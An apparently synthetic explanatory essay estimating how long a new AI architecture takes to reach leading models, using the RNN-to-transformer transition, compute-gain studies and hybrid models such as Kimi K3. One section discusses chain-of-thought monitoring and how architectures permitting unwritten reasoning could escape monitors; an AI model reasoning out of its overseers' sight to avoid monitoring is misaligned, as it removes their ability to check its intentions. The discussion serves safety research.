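# How long a new AI architecture takes to reach leading models, judged from the move from recurrent networks to transformers

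## What exactly is being forecast?

A neural network is a program that passes numbers through layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, a little at a time until the outputs fit a set of examples. In a language model, the examples are texts split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network learns to predict each token from the ones before it. The architecture, which training does not change, is the plan for what each layer computes and how the layers connect. A laboratory can change a model's training data, training method or size and keep the same architecture.

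Until about 2017, the leading language systems were recurrent neural networks (RNNs). In June of that year, eight researchers, most of them at Google, published a different architecture, the transformer, which eventually replaced them. Forecasters often use that change as a precedent when estimating how soon another architecture will replace the transformer in leading models. Leading models, also called frontier models, are those at or near the best general capability available at the time. But the change from RNNs to transformers can be measured over several intervals, and the choice of interval can shift a forecast by years.

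### One token at a time, or all at once

An RNN reads a text in order. At step $t$ it combines the current token $x_t$ with the state from the previous step, $h_{t-1}$, to compute a new state, $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$. The state is a fixed-length list of numbers, so whatever the network retains of a long text has to fit into the same space as what it retains of a short one. Each state also depends on the one before it, so a text of $n$ tokens takes $n$ consecutive steps, no matter how many processors are available. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, identified this sequential computation as the constraint that earlier speed-ups had not removed.

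The transformer carries no such state. For each position in the text, a layer computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of one position's query with every position's key and divides by the square root of the vectors' length, $d$, which stops the products from growing too large for training to work well. The softmax function then turns the results into positive weights that add up to one, and the output for that position is the average of all the values under those weights. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices, the whole operation is

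$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

A language model masks later positions so that no token can use the tokens after it. The formula does not require the result from the previous position, and during training the whole text is available from the start, so the hardware can process every position in parallel.

Attention compares every position with every other, so a text of $n$ tokens requires $n^2$ comparisons. Vaswani and colleagues put the work in one layer at order $n^2 d$ for attention and $n d^2$ for recurrence, where $d$ is the length of the vector representing each token. For a sentence of 50 tokens and vectors of 512 numbers, the width of their base model, that is roughly 1.3 million operations for attention and 13 million for recurrence, ignoring constant factors. Attention therefore took less computation on the sentences that translation systems handled, but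 it takes more once the text is longer than the vectors are wide. At a million tokens and the same width, attention does nearly 2,000 times the work of recurrence.

A trained transformer can't generate tokens in parallel, because each new token depends on the ones before it. It stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so its memory use grows with the text, while an RNN's state stays the same size. This growing memory use motivates much of the effort to replace attention or use less of it.

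A comparison between two architectures means little without their training computation, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train each one. On a standard English-to-German test, the base transformer scored 27.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, after about $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ operations. An ensemble of Google's recurrent translation systems had scored 26.3 after $1.8 \times 10^{20}$ operations, about 55 times as many.

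### Relatives of the two

Some architectural changes don't affect how tokens exchange information. In a mixture of experts, a small gating network picks a few "expert" sub-networks for each input and leaves the rest idle. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* applied this technique at scale in 2017, a few months before the transformer appeared. The technique changes how much of the model runs but leaves any attention layers in place.

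State-space models replace attention with a fixed-size state, like that of recurrent networks, but update it by a simpler rule, $h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$, and compute the output from the state. The computation they need grows in proportion to the length of the text. The best-known example is *Mamba* (2023), which matched or beat strong transformers in the paper's own tests.

Linear attention is hard to classify by name, because it is a form of attention that can also be written as an RNN. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, replaced the softmax comparison with a plain product of transformed queries and keys, $\phi(q)^\top \phi(k)$. The layer can then multiply keys by values first and keep a running sum, $S_t = S_{t-1} + \phi(k_t)v_t^\top$, which each query reads instead of being compared with every key. This reduces the work for $n$ tokens from order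 $n^2$ to order $n$. The update rule is also that of an RNN, since it computes a new state from the old state and the current token. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) proves that one head of linear attention of dimension $d$ is exactly equivalent to an RNN layer with a state of $d^2 + d$ numbers, yet it calls a network that mixes such layers with ordinary attention a "Hybrid Transformer".

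### Two waits

The time until another architecture takes over has two parts. The arrival time is the wait until somebody invents the successor, and the adoption lag is the time from its first publication until it reaches a stated milestone of use in leading models. The transformer was first published in June 2017, so the years since then are evidence only about the adoption lag.

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* treats the arrival of a new architecture and its adoption as separate questions. The essay addresses people who think that language models can never become artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system as capable as humans in every area, and who conclude that AGI must be far off. To estimate when something as important as the transformer will next arrive, it uses Lindy's law, the rule that a thing's expected remaining life grows with its age. The transformer is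 nine years old, so the rule suggests nine more years, with a 25% chance of a successor within three. On adoption, the essay argues that ChatGPT came five years after the transformer mostly because scaling up took time, and that the laboratories have already scaled up. That argument depends on what caused the delay, but separating the two questions is sound whether or not it holds.

A forecaster in December 2026 who predicts 2031 because the last transition took five years is assuming that the successor is published that month. If the successor appears three years later and then needs five years, the date is 2034. If it appeared in December 2023, as an admirer of Mamba might hold, the date is 2028. The opposite mistake is to treat a Lindy estimate of when the successor will be invented as the date it will take over.

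Adding the optimistic figures for the two waits does not give a total that is equally likely. If the waits are independent and each has a 25% chance of ending by its early date, the chance that both do is only one in sixteen.

### Starting and stopping the clock

An adoption lag needs a start event, and there are at least three candidates. The earliest is the first precursor. Vaswani and colleagues note that attention was already in use before the transformer, in all but a few cases alongside a recurrent network, so one could date the transformer's beginnings to those earlier systems. But precursors are easy to pick out once the winning architecture is known, and a forecaster reading this year's papers doesn't yet know which one will win.

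The first paper is a clearer starting point because it has a public date. The first working demonstration, in which the architecture matches or beats the dominant one on a task that matters, may come later. For the transformer, both came in 2017, when "Attention Is All You Need" reported record translation scores after three and a half days of training on eight graphics processors. For other architectures, they can be years apart. A laboratory that keeps its designs secret could also put a new architecture into a leading model before any paper exists, which would leave outsiders with no start date.

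The choice of end event matters just as much. It could be first use, when one leading model is built on the architecture, or dominance, when most leading models are. It could also be the first mass product, which Astral Codex Ten uses when it counts five years to ChatGPT.

The mass product is the easiest of these to remember but probably the worst measure of an architecture, because its timing depends on commercial decisions. The Chinese business outlet Huxiu reports in *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026) that Google declined on safety grounds to release Meena, a chatbot that Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, wanted to put out. Shazeer left in 2021 to found a chatbot company. If Google had released Meena, a mass product might have arrived a year or more sooner with the same technology.

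### A model with a quarter of its attention left

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, shows how much these definitions matter. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion parameters; the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives 104 billion as the number active for any one token. Three of every four layers use a form of linear attention called Kimi Delta Attention, according to a diagram in Kimi's launch post. The rest use full softmax attention, which compares every position with every other.

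The prediction-market site Manifold has a question, *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, that depends on what counts as a transformer. Traders put the chance at 51%. Under the question's written rule, which is more careful than most, a model qualifies if attention does most of the mixing of information between tokens, and linear attention counts as attention. All of Kimi K3's attention layers therefore count, whether linear or full.

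But the rule also excludes models that mix tokens mainly by recurrence. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Kimi Delta Attention, describes that layer as making better use of "finite-state RNN memory". If the layer counts as recurrent, then about three-quarters of the model's layers are recurrent. Because the rule counts parameters, the model would then fail it unless the full attention layers are far larger than the others.

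*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) lists 54 layers of Mamba-2, a state-space design, and 10 of self-attention in the 56-billion-parameter version of Nemotron-H. Manifold's rule disqualifies this model because it uses state-space operations. The rule allows linear attention, even though *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a mathematical result that places it in the same family as state-space recurrence.

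One could instead ask which layers contribute most to a hybrid, a model that mixes full attention layers with recurrent, state-space or linear ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that removing the linear layers from one hybrid worsened perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by a factor of more than 35,000. Removing the full attention layers worsened it by a factor of about 82. This suggests that the linear layers contribute most, but the test is crude. Linear layers made up three-quarters of the model, and a network will fail without that many of the layers it was trained with, whatever their type.

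Training separate models with different mixes is more informative. In the Kimi Linear experiments, perplexity barely changed. It was 5.77 with only full attention, 5.65 with three linear layers to each full one, and 5.70 with seven to one. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) also found that prediction quality barely changed with the mix, but recall did. On a test of retrieving items from long texts, purely linear models scored between about 0.1 and 0.35, against 0.42 for full attention. At three to one, most designs came close to the full attention score or passed it.

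Chen and colleagues explain why the last quarter is hard to give up. A state of fixed size holds a fixed number of bits, so it cannot keep every exact detail of a long enough text, however good the training. In one of their small experiments, a recurrent model with a state of 64 numbers got 99.4% of exact retrievals wrong, and adding a single full attention layer eliminated the errors. As they point out, the layer also added memory, so the comparison was not on equal budgets, but it does show that the added memory is for exact retrieval.

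Kimi K3 has mostly stopped using full attention but still depends on it. Judged by this model alone, the transformer has not been replaced, but leading models no longer rely mainly on full attention. The least misleading label for it is "hybrid", a category separate from both transformers and outright successors.

It counts as a leading model if "leading" means "at or near the best", but not if it means "the best". By Kimi's own account, it trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol, the strongest closed models of that month, and beats the others tested. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) places it very near the frontier at release, second only to Fable 5 on one test of knowledge work.

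If Kimi K3 counts, hybrids of this kind were first used in July 2026, and the lag depends on the start event. Raschka (2026), in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, calls the model essentially a scaled-up production version of Kimi Linear, which had 48 billion parameters and appeared at the end of October 2025. The lag is about nine months counting from Kimi Linear, or six years counting from the first linear attention paper in June 2020. Nine months is the better figure if the start event is a working demonstration, because Zhang and colleagues present Kimi Linear as the first design of its type to beat full attention under fair comparison.

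Linear attention has not yet become dominant, counting from either start. Huxiu wrote in June 2026 that almost every mainstream model was still based on the transformer. Linear attention's time to dominance is therefore censored, meaning that only a minimum is known, currently more than six years.

### Who needs the date

The forecast matters to safety researchers because one of their tools depends on how transformers work. Many current models reason in writing before they answer, and a second system can check that chain of thought for signs of intended misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why some of this reasoning has to be written down. Inside a transformer, information moves up through the layers and across to later positions, but it can get from a late layer back to an early one only through a token that the model writes and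 then reads. Because the number of layers is fixed, a long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through the text, where by default people can follow it.

An architecture that let a model carry out long reasoning in its internal vectors would remove that necessity. Korbak and colleagues therefore suggest that developers consider whether to go ahead with an architecture whose reasoning nobody can monitor, and document the decision if they deploy it. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) proposes a way to argue that a system is safe to deploy, but the argument requires the most advanced AIs to "keep looking like LLMs with monitorable chains-of-thought".

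Architecture is only one factor in whether a model's reasoning can be monitored. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) observes that recent models' growing ability to reason without writing already casts doubt on monitoring, and reports that training can restore some of what a monitor needs. The label "transformer" is also an imprecise guide to how much a model can reason without writing. Chen and colleagues argue, assuming an unproved conjecture in complexity theory, that a recurrent state can carry out chains of dependent steps that a fixed stack of attention layers cannot. Kimi K3 could therefore count as a transformer on Manifold and still have more room for unwritten reasoning than a pure transformer. It would take experiments to show how much of that room it uses. The milestone to watch for monitoring is a new architecture's first use in a leading model, because a single leading model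 that reasons without writing is enough to cause the problem.

Sceptics such as Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus hold that language models are the wrong route to AGI and that something else must be developed first. How reassuring that is depends on both how long a new architecture takes to arrive and how long it then takes to reach leading models.

AI labs most need to know when a new architecture will arrive, because they must decide how much to spend looking for a successor while the current one is still improving. Huxiu reports that Shazeer left Google again in June 2026, this time to lead architecture research at OpenAI.

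## How long did leading systems take to move from recurrent networks to transformers?

"Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer on 12 June 2017 and reported higher translation scores than any recurrent system had reached. A leading language model built on the transformer followed after one year, a model that works much like today's leaders after almost three, and ChatGPT after more than five. Which lag to use depends on the question, so it helps to know what happened at each date and which systems were still recurrent.

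### A young incumbent

The transformer displaced the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of RNN published in 1997. An LSTM has learned gates that control how much of its old state it keeps at each step. In 2014 the leading machine translation systems were still phrase-based rather than built on LSTMs, meaning they assembled a translation from a stored table of phrases and their equivalents.

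That September, *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) showed that LSTMs could translate on their own. One LSTM read the source sentence and compressed it into 8,000 numbers, and another wrote the translation from those numbers. An ensemble of five such models scored 34.8 BLEU from English to French, against 33.3 for a phrase-based baseline and 37.0 for the best system of the year. Training took about ten days on eight graphics processors. The models also read the source sentence backwards, which put its opening words next to the opening words of the translation. This change alone raised a model's score from 25.9 to 30.6, so a plain LSTM evidently did worse when related words were far apart.

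In the same month, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, blamed the single fixed-length vector and proposed a way round it. Their network keeps a separate vector $h_j$ for each source word. Before it writes word $i$ of the translation, it scores every $h_j$ against its current state, turns the scores into weights $\alpha_{ij}$ with a softmax, and computes the average

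$$c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j$$

This method is called attention, and its weighted average is close to the one inside a transformer. Among models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the score from 17.8 to 26.8, and the model with attention showed no decline on sentences of 50 words or more. But attention only supplemented the RNNs, which still produced every $h_j$ and generated the output.

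Two years later Google used the combination in its translation system. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes eight LSTM layers for reading the source sentence and eight for writing the translation, connected by attention. In side-by-side comparisons, people found 60% fewer errors in its translations than in those of Google's phrase-based system. Baidu and the translation company Systran also adopted recurrent systems, and *The Best of Both Worlds* (2018) calls the approach the de facto standard of the period.

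When the transformer appeared, Google Translate had used recurrent networks for well under a year. The LSTM, a type of recurrent network, was twenty years old by then, but it had led machine translation for a much shorter time.

### What the transformer had shown by June 2017

The larger of the two main models that Vaswani and colleagues trained scored 28.4 on English-to-German translation, two points above every earlier system, including ensembles. It scored 41.8 on English-to-French. The best earlier ensembles had scored 26.4 and 41.3 using convolutional networks, which slide small filters along the text. Convolutional networks had therefore already narrowly overtaken recurrent ones in translation before the transformer overtook both.

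The training cost is easy to reconstruct. The run of three and a half days lasted about 302,000 seconds, and Vaswani and colleagues credited each of the eight processors with 9.5 trillion operations per second:

$$8 \times 9.5 \times 10^{12} \times 302{,}400 \approx 2.3 \times 10^{19}$$

Their estimate for a single copy of Google's recurrent system was the same, and that system scored 24.6 on the German test.

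The French result is a little uncertain because the paper's abstract and results table give 41.8, while its running text gives 41.0. At 41.0, the transformer would still have beaten every earlier single model, but not the two best ensembles. The German result has no such discrepancy, so it is the main evidence for a lag of zero. The evidence outside translation was weaker. On a standard test of grammatical parsing, the transformer scored 92.7, below the 93.3 that a recurrent model had already reached.

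RNNs then made a comeback that most short histories leave out. In April 2018, ten months after the transformer's debut, *The Best of Both Worlds* took modelling and training techniques that had arrived with the newer architectures and applied them to an RNN. The improved RNN beat earlier recurrent, convolutional and transformer systems on the German and French tests that the transformer had first been tested on. Hybrids that combined parts of the different designs did better still. The RNN's result suggests that part of the transformer's early lead came from techniques that RNNs could borrow. The lag of zero months is the time to a first win, and in June 2017 nobody could be sure that the win would last.

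### The first leading language model

Translation systems learn from pairs of sentences, but today's leading models descend from work on pretraining, in which a network first learns to predict ordinary text and then adapts to particular tasks. The notable new work on pretraining still used LSTMs well into 2018.

In January 2018, *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* introduced ULMFiT, a method for pretraining one language model and adapting it to many kinds of document. ULMFiT used an ordinary LSTM without attention, described in the paper as the state-of-the-art language model. In February, *Deep contextualized word representations* introduced ELMo, which ran a two-layer LSTM over a sentence in both directions and passed its internal states to other systems to represent the words. ELMo set records in question answering and sentiment analysis. An observer that spring,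 eight or nine months after the transformer paper, could reasonably have concluded that the transformer was an architecture for translation.

The wiki *Timeline of transformers* dates OpenAI's first GPT to 11 June 2018, one day short of a year after the transformer. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained this model, a 12-layer transformer, on more than 7,000 unpublished books. They then adapted it to 12 tasks and got the best results to date on nine of them.

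"Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training" also reports how much the architecture mattered. Replacing the transformer with an LSTM, with the rest of the method unchanged, lowered the average score from 74.7 to 69.1. Keeping the transformer but skipping pretraining lowered it to 59.9. Pretraining therefore mattered much more than the change of architecture, and researchers had developed pretraining on LSTMs. The 5.6-point difference between architectures may even overstate the transformer's advantage, because the LSTM had a single wide layer and the transformer had twelve layers. The one-year milestone can't be credited to the transformer alone, since it also depended on a new training method.

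Whether the first GPT led by enough to count is also debatable. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) reports that GPT averaged 75.1 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, against 74.0 for the best earlier results and 71.0 for an LSTM system with ELMo and attention.

Google's BERT took a decisive lead in October 2018, 16 months after the transformer was published. BERT is a transformer trained to fill in masked words, so it can use the text on both sides of a gap, whereas GPT could use only the text to the left. The version that Devlin and colleagues matched to GPT in size averaged 79.6, and a version three times larger averaged 82.1. BERT also set records on eleven tasks. Devlin and colleagues left out a full description of the architecture because, they wrote, the use of transformers "has become common". Transformers therefore took 12 months to reach a leading language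 model, or 16 if the model must have a decisive lead.

### From the laboratory to the public

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) describes it as a direct scale-up of the first GPT, with more than ten times the parameters (1.5 billion) and more than ten times the data. Without training on the specific test sets, it broke records for predicting text on several of them. On WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, it lowered the record perplexity from 18.3 to 17.5. It remained far from the best on tasks such as translation and summarisation. OpenAI held back the full model for fear of misuse, so the February date is when it was announced, not when other people could use it.

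Transformers reached their first very large product at 28 months, when Google announced on 25 October 2019 that it was adding BERT to English-language web searches in the United States (Abril, 2019, *Google Says Its Latest Tech Tweak Provides Better Search Results. Here's How*). Google's *Understanding searches better than ever before* said that one in ten of those searches would benefit, and that some of the models were so demanding that Google needed its own specialised chips to serve the results. The date shows how soon a company trusted transformers with a product that handles billions of queries, but not how long they took to replace RNNs, because the older methods Google describes in the same post worked largely by matching keywords.

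GPT-3 followed in May 2020, 35 months after the transformer paper, with 175 billion parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) traces the growth of transformer language models from 100 million parameters in the first GPT to 17 billion in the largest model before GPT-3. GPT-3 was therefore about 1,750 times the size of the first GPT, released two years earlier. Users could now have a model attempt a new task by giving it an instruction and a few examples in the prompt, with no further training. GPT-3 answered 71.2% of questions correctly this way on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and beat models that had been trained for the task under the same closed-book conditions. It still did poorly on some tests of inference and reading comprehension. But unlike BERT, it was a general model that took instructions in plain language, as the systems people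 now call leading models do.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 (HISTORY.com, *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*, 2025). That was 65 months after the transformer paper, and it is the source of the popular figure of five years. According to OpenAI (2022), ChatGPT was adapted from a model in the GPT-3.5 series, using human ratings of its answers, and that model finished training in early 2022. Most of a year therefore passed between the end of that training and ChatGPT's release, and the architecture had little to do with this delay.

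### Where recurrence survived

Game-playing systems kept using LSTMs well after language models had switched to transformers, so AI as a whole did not switch within a year. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019, made its decisions with a large LSTM. AlphaStar, DeepMind's player of the strategy game StarCraft II, reached grandmaster level in October 2019. It used a transformer to process the list of units on the map and an LSTM at its core to carry information from one moment to the next. A player has to act thousands of times in a game while keeping track of what has happened, and an LSTM's fixed-size state does that with little computation.

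Google Translate is a more telling case, because the transformer first became known for its results in translation. One of the transformer's inventors, Łukasz Kaiser, had also worked on Google's recurrent translation system of 2016. Yet Google announced the replacement of that system only on 8 June 2020, in *Recent Advances in Google Translate* (Caswell and Liang, 2020). The new models used a transformer encoder to read the source sentence but still used an RNN decoder to write the translation.

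Google kept the RNN as the decoder because, by Caswell and Liang's account, it produced text much faster than a transformer decoder, which was not significantly better in quality. They found that most of the transformer's advantage in quality came from the encoder. Speed matters a lot in a free service that covers more than a hundred languages. Efficient generation is also a large part of the appeal of the linear layers in Kimi K3.

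The 36 months to this announcement is a loose measure. Google introduced the improvements over the preceding year, so the encoder may have gone into service some months earlier. The decoder was still recurrent at the announcement, so 36 months is only a lower bound on the time taken to remove RNNs from the product completely. Scores rose by an average of 5 BLEU over the old system, but better training data and other changes contributed, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of the new architecture alone.

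### Counting the months

The times in the table are differences between calendar months, so any entry can be off by up to a month. The last column counts from Bahdanau and colleagues' attention paper.

| Milestone | Date | Months from June 2017 | Months from September 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer paper, with record translation scores | June 2017 | 0 | 33 |
| First GPT | June 2018 | 12 | 45 |
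| BERT | October 2018 | 16 | 49 |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 20 | 53 |
| BERT in Google Search | October 2019 | 28 | 61 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 35 | 68 |
| Google Translate's half-transformer system announced | June 2020 | 36 | 69 |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | 65 | 98 |

The table has no row for dominance because no single event marks it. When BERT appeared, transformers held the records on the main tests of language understanding, and BERT's inventors treated the architecture as standard. By the time of GPT-3, a series of ever larger transformers had led the field for two years. Most leading language models therefore became transformers between 16 and 35 months after "Attention Is All You Need", probably nearer 16 months in research and nearer 35 in products. A more precise date would require an agreed list of leading models and a count of how many were transformers each quarter.

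Which row to use depends on what the forecaster wants to know. A safety researcher, for example, needs the date of first use. If someone publishes a worthy successor to the transformer in December 2026, and its adoption takes exactly as long as the transformer's did, that date would fall between December 2027 and April 2028.

An investor in chips designed for transformers has more time, because those chips lose their market only when most computation moves to a new architecture. The range for dominance would put that change between April 2028 and November 2029. Google still used an RNN for part of its translation service three years after its own researchers published the transformer, and a company with customers to serve may well delay switching again.

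The 65 months to ChatGPT give an estimate of May 2032 for when ordinary people would notice a new architecture. That figure doesn't suit technical questions, because by ChatGPT's release transformers had run inside Google Search for three years without most users knowing.

The zero in the first row shows that the paper introducing a new architecture can also report its first convincing result. The absence of a promising new architecture today is therefore weak evidence that none will lead a benchmark next month. The zero doesn't indicate how long such an architecture would then take to reach leading models.

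### Starting the clock in 2014

Counting from attention instead of the transformer adds 33 months to every row. Proportionally, this affects the early milestones most. The time to the first GPT almost quadruples, from one year to nearly four, while the time to ChatGPT grows by half, from about five and a half years to just over eight.

There is a case for counting from 2014, when attention, the transformer's central operation, was already in print. "Attention Is All You Need" later showed that a network could rely on it alone. But attention was first used to improve RNNs, and it was part of the recurrent system that Google put into service in 2016. A forecaster in 2015 would have seen it as an improvement to RNNs rather than a rival, and that view would have been correct until 2017.

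The earlier start date, September 2014, is also somewhat arbitrary, because attention had precursors. Sutskever and colleagues credit an earlier attention mechanism to a 2013 paper by Alex Graves, and starting there would add another year. June 2017 is the better start for measuring an architecture's adoption lag. The 33 months before it are better counted as part of the arrival time, because researchers spent them turning a useful component into a complete design.

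Attention took 33 months to go from helping an RNN to replacing it in a published design, and 45 months to reach a leading language model with no recurrence. These figures are relevant to anyone watching a component of today's models, such as linear attention. Kimi K3 already uses linear attention for part of its computation, much as Google's translation system used attention. However, the figures come from a component that succeeded.

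## Why did the move take years rather than months or decades?

The transformer beat recurrent networks in its first paper and ran well on processors that companies already owned, so nobody had to wait decades for suitable machines. Leading language models took longer because they also needed generative pretraining, which OpenAI combined with the transformer only in 2018. GPT-3 then needed thousands of times more computation than the translation systems of 2017. Developing pretraining and scaling up computation probably account for most of the three years between "Attention Is All You Need" and GPT-3.

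Researchers have measured the transformer's advantage over LSTMs, but their estimates differ widely. Claims about how much each cause delayed or sped up the move are mostly inference, because nobody can rerun those years with one cause removed.

### Counting an advantage in computation

The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a new method cuts the training computation needed to match the old method's performance. If an LSTM needs $10^{18}$ operations to reach some level of performance and a transformer needs $10^{17}$, the gain is 10. The gain can vary with scale, so let $f(C)$ be the gain when the old method is trained with $C$ operations. The new method then needs $C/f(C)$ operations to match it.

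Performance here means loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. Some loss is irreducible, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest tends to fall as a power of the training computation. Suppose it is $aC^{-\alpha}$ for the old architecture and $bC^{-\beta}$ for the new one. The two match when

$$aC^{-\alpha} = b\left(\frac{C}{f(C)}\right)^{-\beta}$$

and solving for the gain gives

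$$f(C) = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\beta} C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}$$

If the exponents are equal, $C$ drops out and the gain is constant. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the gain grows with the training budget, even if nobody improves the new architecture further. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether the transformer shifted the curve or made it steeper.

### Tiny models and a long extrapolation

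Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured the two curves by training single-layer LSTMs of about 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and transformers of about 1.6 to 29 million on the same web text. They tuned the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, separately for each family. After subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9, they fitted a power law to the best results at each level of computation.

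The LSTM's exponent was 0.067 and the transformer's 0.093, with coefficients of 39.7 and 86.2. With these values, the formula becomes roughly

$$f(C) \approx 0.00024 \cdot C^{0.28}$$

The gain is about 7 at $10^{16}$ operations, 26 at $10^{18}$ and just over 90 at $10^{20}$. It nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in computation.

Gundlach and colleagues report a gain of 7.9 at a reducible loss of 3.4 and of 29 at the more demanding loss of 2.5. They extrapolate to a gain of about 77 at the amount of computation typical of 2017. For 2023, they estimate a gain of 352 at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, this time comparing LSTMs with early transformers whose size and data follow the rules of 2020.

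A single copy of Google's recurrent translation system took about $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ operations to train, and at that budget the formula gives a gain of about 62. An advantage that large was hard to miss, and the transformer's first paper reported better translations for much less computation. It was harder to see that the advantage grows with the training budget, because a comparison at one budget can't show this. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that training budgets for notable models grow by a factor of 4.1 each year. At that rate, the gain over LSTMs rises by almost half each year without any new invention.

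The weakest part of this work is how far it extrapolates. The largest LSTM run used about $10^{17}$ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The 2017 figure requires extrapolating to a few hundred times that amount, and the 2023 figure to more than 100,000 times. Even the gain of 29 seems to depend on extending the LSTM's curve somewhat past its largest run.

A small error in slope produces a very large error in the estimate over such distances. Gundlach and colleagues estimated the total gain from all the innovations they counted at a factor of 3,360 by 2023, most of it from the move to transformers. When they changed the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction and held the curve fixed at $10^{16}$ operations, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860.

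The LSTMs may also have been poorly tuned. Transformers have had years of work on scaling, but Gundlach and colleagues say they found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They say a thorough search of settings at every size might improve how LSTMs scale.

One of their own checks shows how much a single setting can matter. An LSTM trained with the recommended dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, reached a loss of 6.5. Without dropout it reached 5.9. On their fitted LSTM curve, getting the same improvement would take about eight times as much computation, which is roughly the whole gap measured at the easier threshold. This estimate is rough because such a poor loss lies outside the range of the fit. They removed dropout from the main experiments and also tried two-layer LSTMs, which did worse, but another setting with a similarly large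 effect may remain undiscovered.

Other comparisons of slopes give conflicting results. Gundlach and colleagues cite work on speech in which transformers scaled more steeply than LSTMs, and work on translation in which architecture hardly changed the exponent. Transformers probably scale more steeply, but the figure of 352 is only a guess at the effect of that difference.

### A statistical estimate

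In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used published results, instead of training new models, to estimate the gain from transformers. Their data covered 103 transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent, that researchers had tested on standard collections of text. They fitted a scaling law to all of them, allowing the reducible loss of transformers to be lower by a fixed percentage. The best fit was 4.6%. Because loss falls slowly as computation increases, that reduction is equivalent to using 7.2 times as much computation, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7.

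Later citations of the paper by Ho and colleagues can be misleading. Gundlach and colleagues credit it with a 60-fold gain from the transformer, but the paper only quotes a figure of 61 from earlier work by Hernandez and Brown. That figure compares a 2017 transformer with a 2014 recurrent system on English-to-French translation, so it includes three years of other improvements. Ho and colleagues' own estimate for the transformer is 7.2-fold, though their abstract doesn't give a figure for it.

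| Source | Scale | Gain | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Reducible loss of 3.4 | 7.9 | Small-scale experiment |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Reducible loss of 2.5 | 29 | Small-scale experiment |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Computation typical of 2017 | about 77 | Extrapolation |
| Gundlach and colleagues | $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations | 352 | Extrapolation |
| Ho and colleagues | $10^{22}$ operations | 6.6 (3.2 to 28.2) | Statistical fit |
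| Ho and colleagues | $10^{25}$ operations | 7.2 (3.3 to 45.7) | Statistical fit |

The estimated statistical gain barely changes between $10^{22}$ and $10^{25}$ operations, but the chosen model couldn't detect a growing advantage because it gives every architecture the same exponents. Ho and colleagues also tried models in which the exponents varied, and these predicted the data about as well. Their data therefore don't show whether the transformer's advantage is constant or grows with compute.

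The experiments have the advantage of holding the training text fixed, while the published results give recurrent models a better chance because they come largely from researchers who were trying to make their own recurrent models win. Both are consistent with a 7- to 80-fold gain at 2017 budgets. In the statistical model, better algorithms of all kinds halve the computation needed for a given performance every 8.4 months, so a 7.2-fold gain equals about two years of ordinary progress. On that estimate, a field without transformers would have fallen noticeably behind, but hardly by decades.

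### The later tokens

The transformer's advantage also depends on the length of the text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained LSTMs and transformers on the same web pages in stretches of 1,024 tokens and compared models with equal numbers of parameters. The LSTMs predicted the early tokens as well as the transformers did, but predicted the later ones less well. One would expect this if an LSTM's fixed-size state has trouble keeping what it needs from a long text.

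Gundlach and colleagues used sequences of only 128 tokens, which suited the LSTMs, so the gains they measured from switching to transformers may be too low for longer texts. On the other hand, they followed an earlier training recipe that carried the error signal back through only 32 tokens at a time, which made it harder for the LSTMs to learn long-range connections. Ho and colleagues did not control for text length and warn that evaluations on more than 1,000 tokens may show a larger gain.

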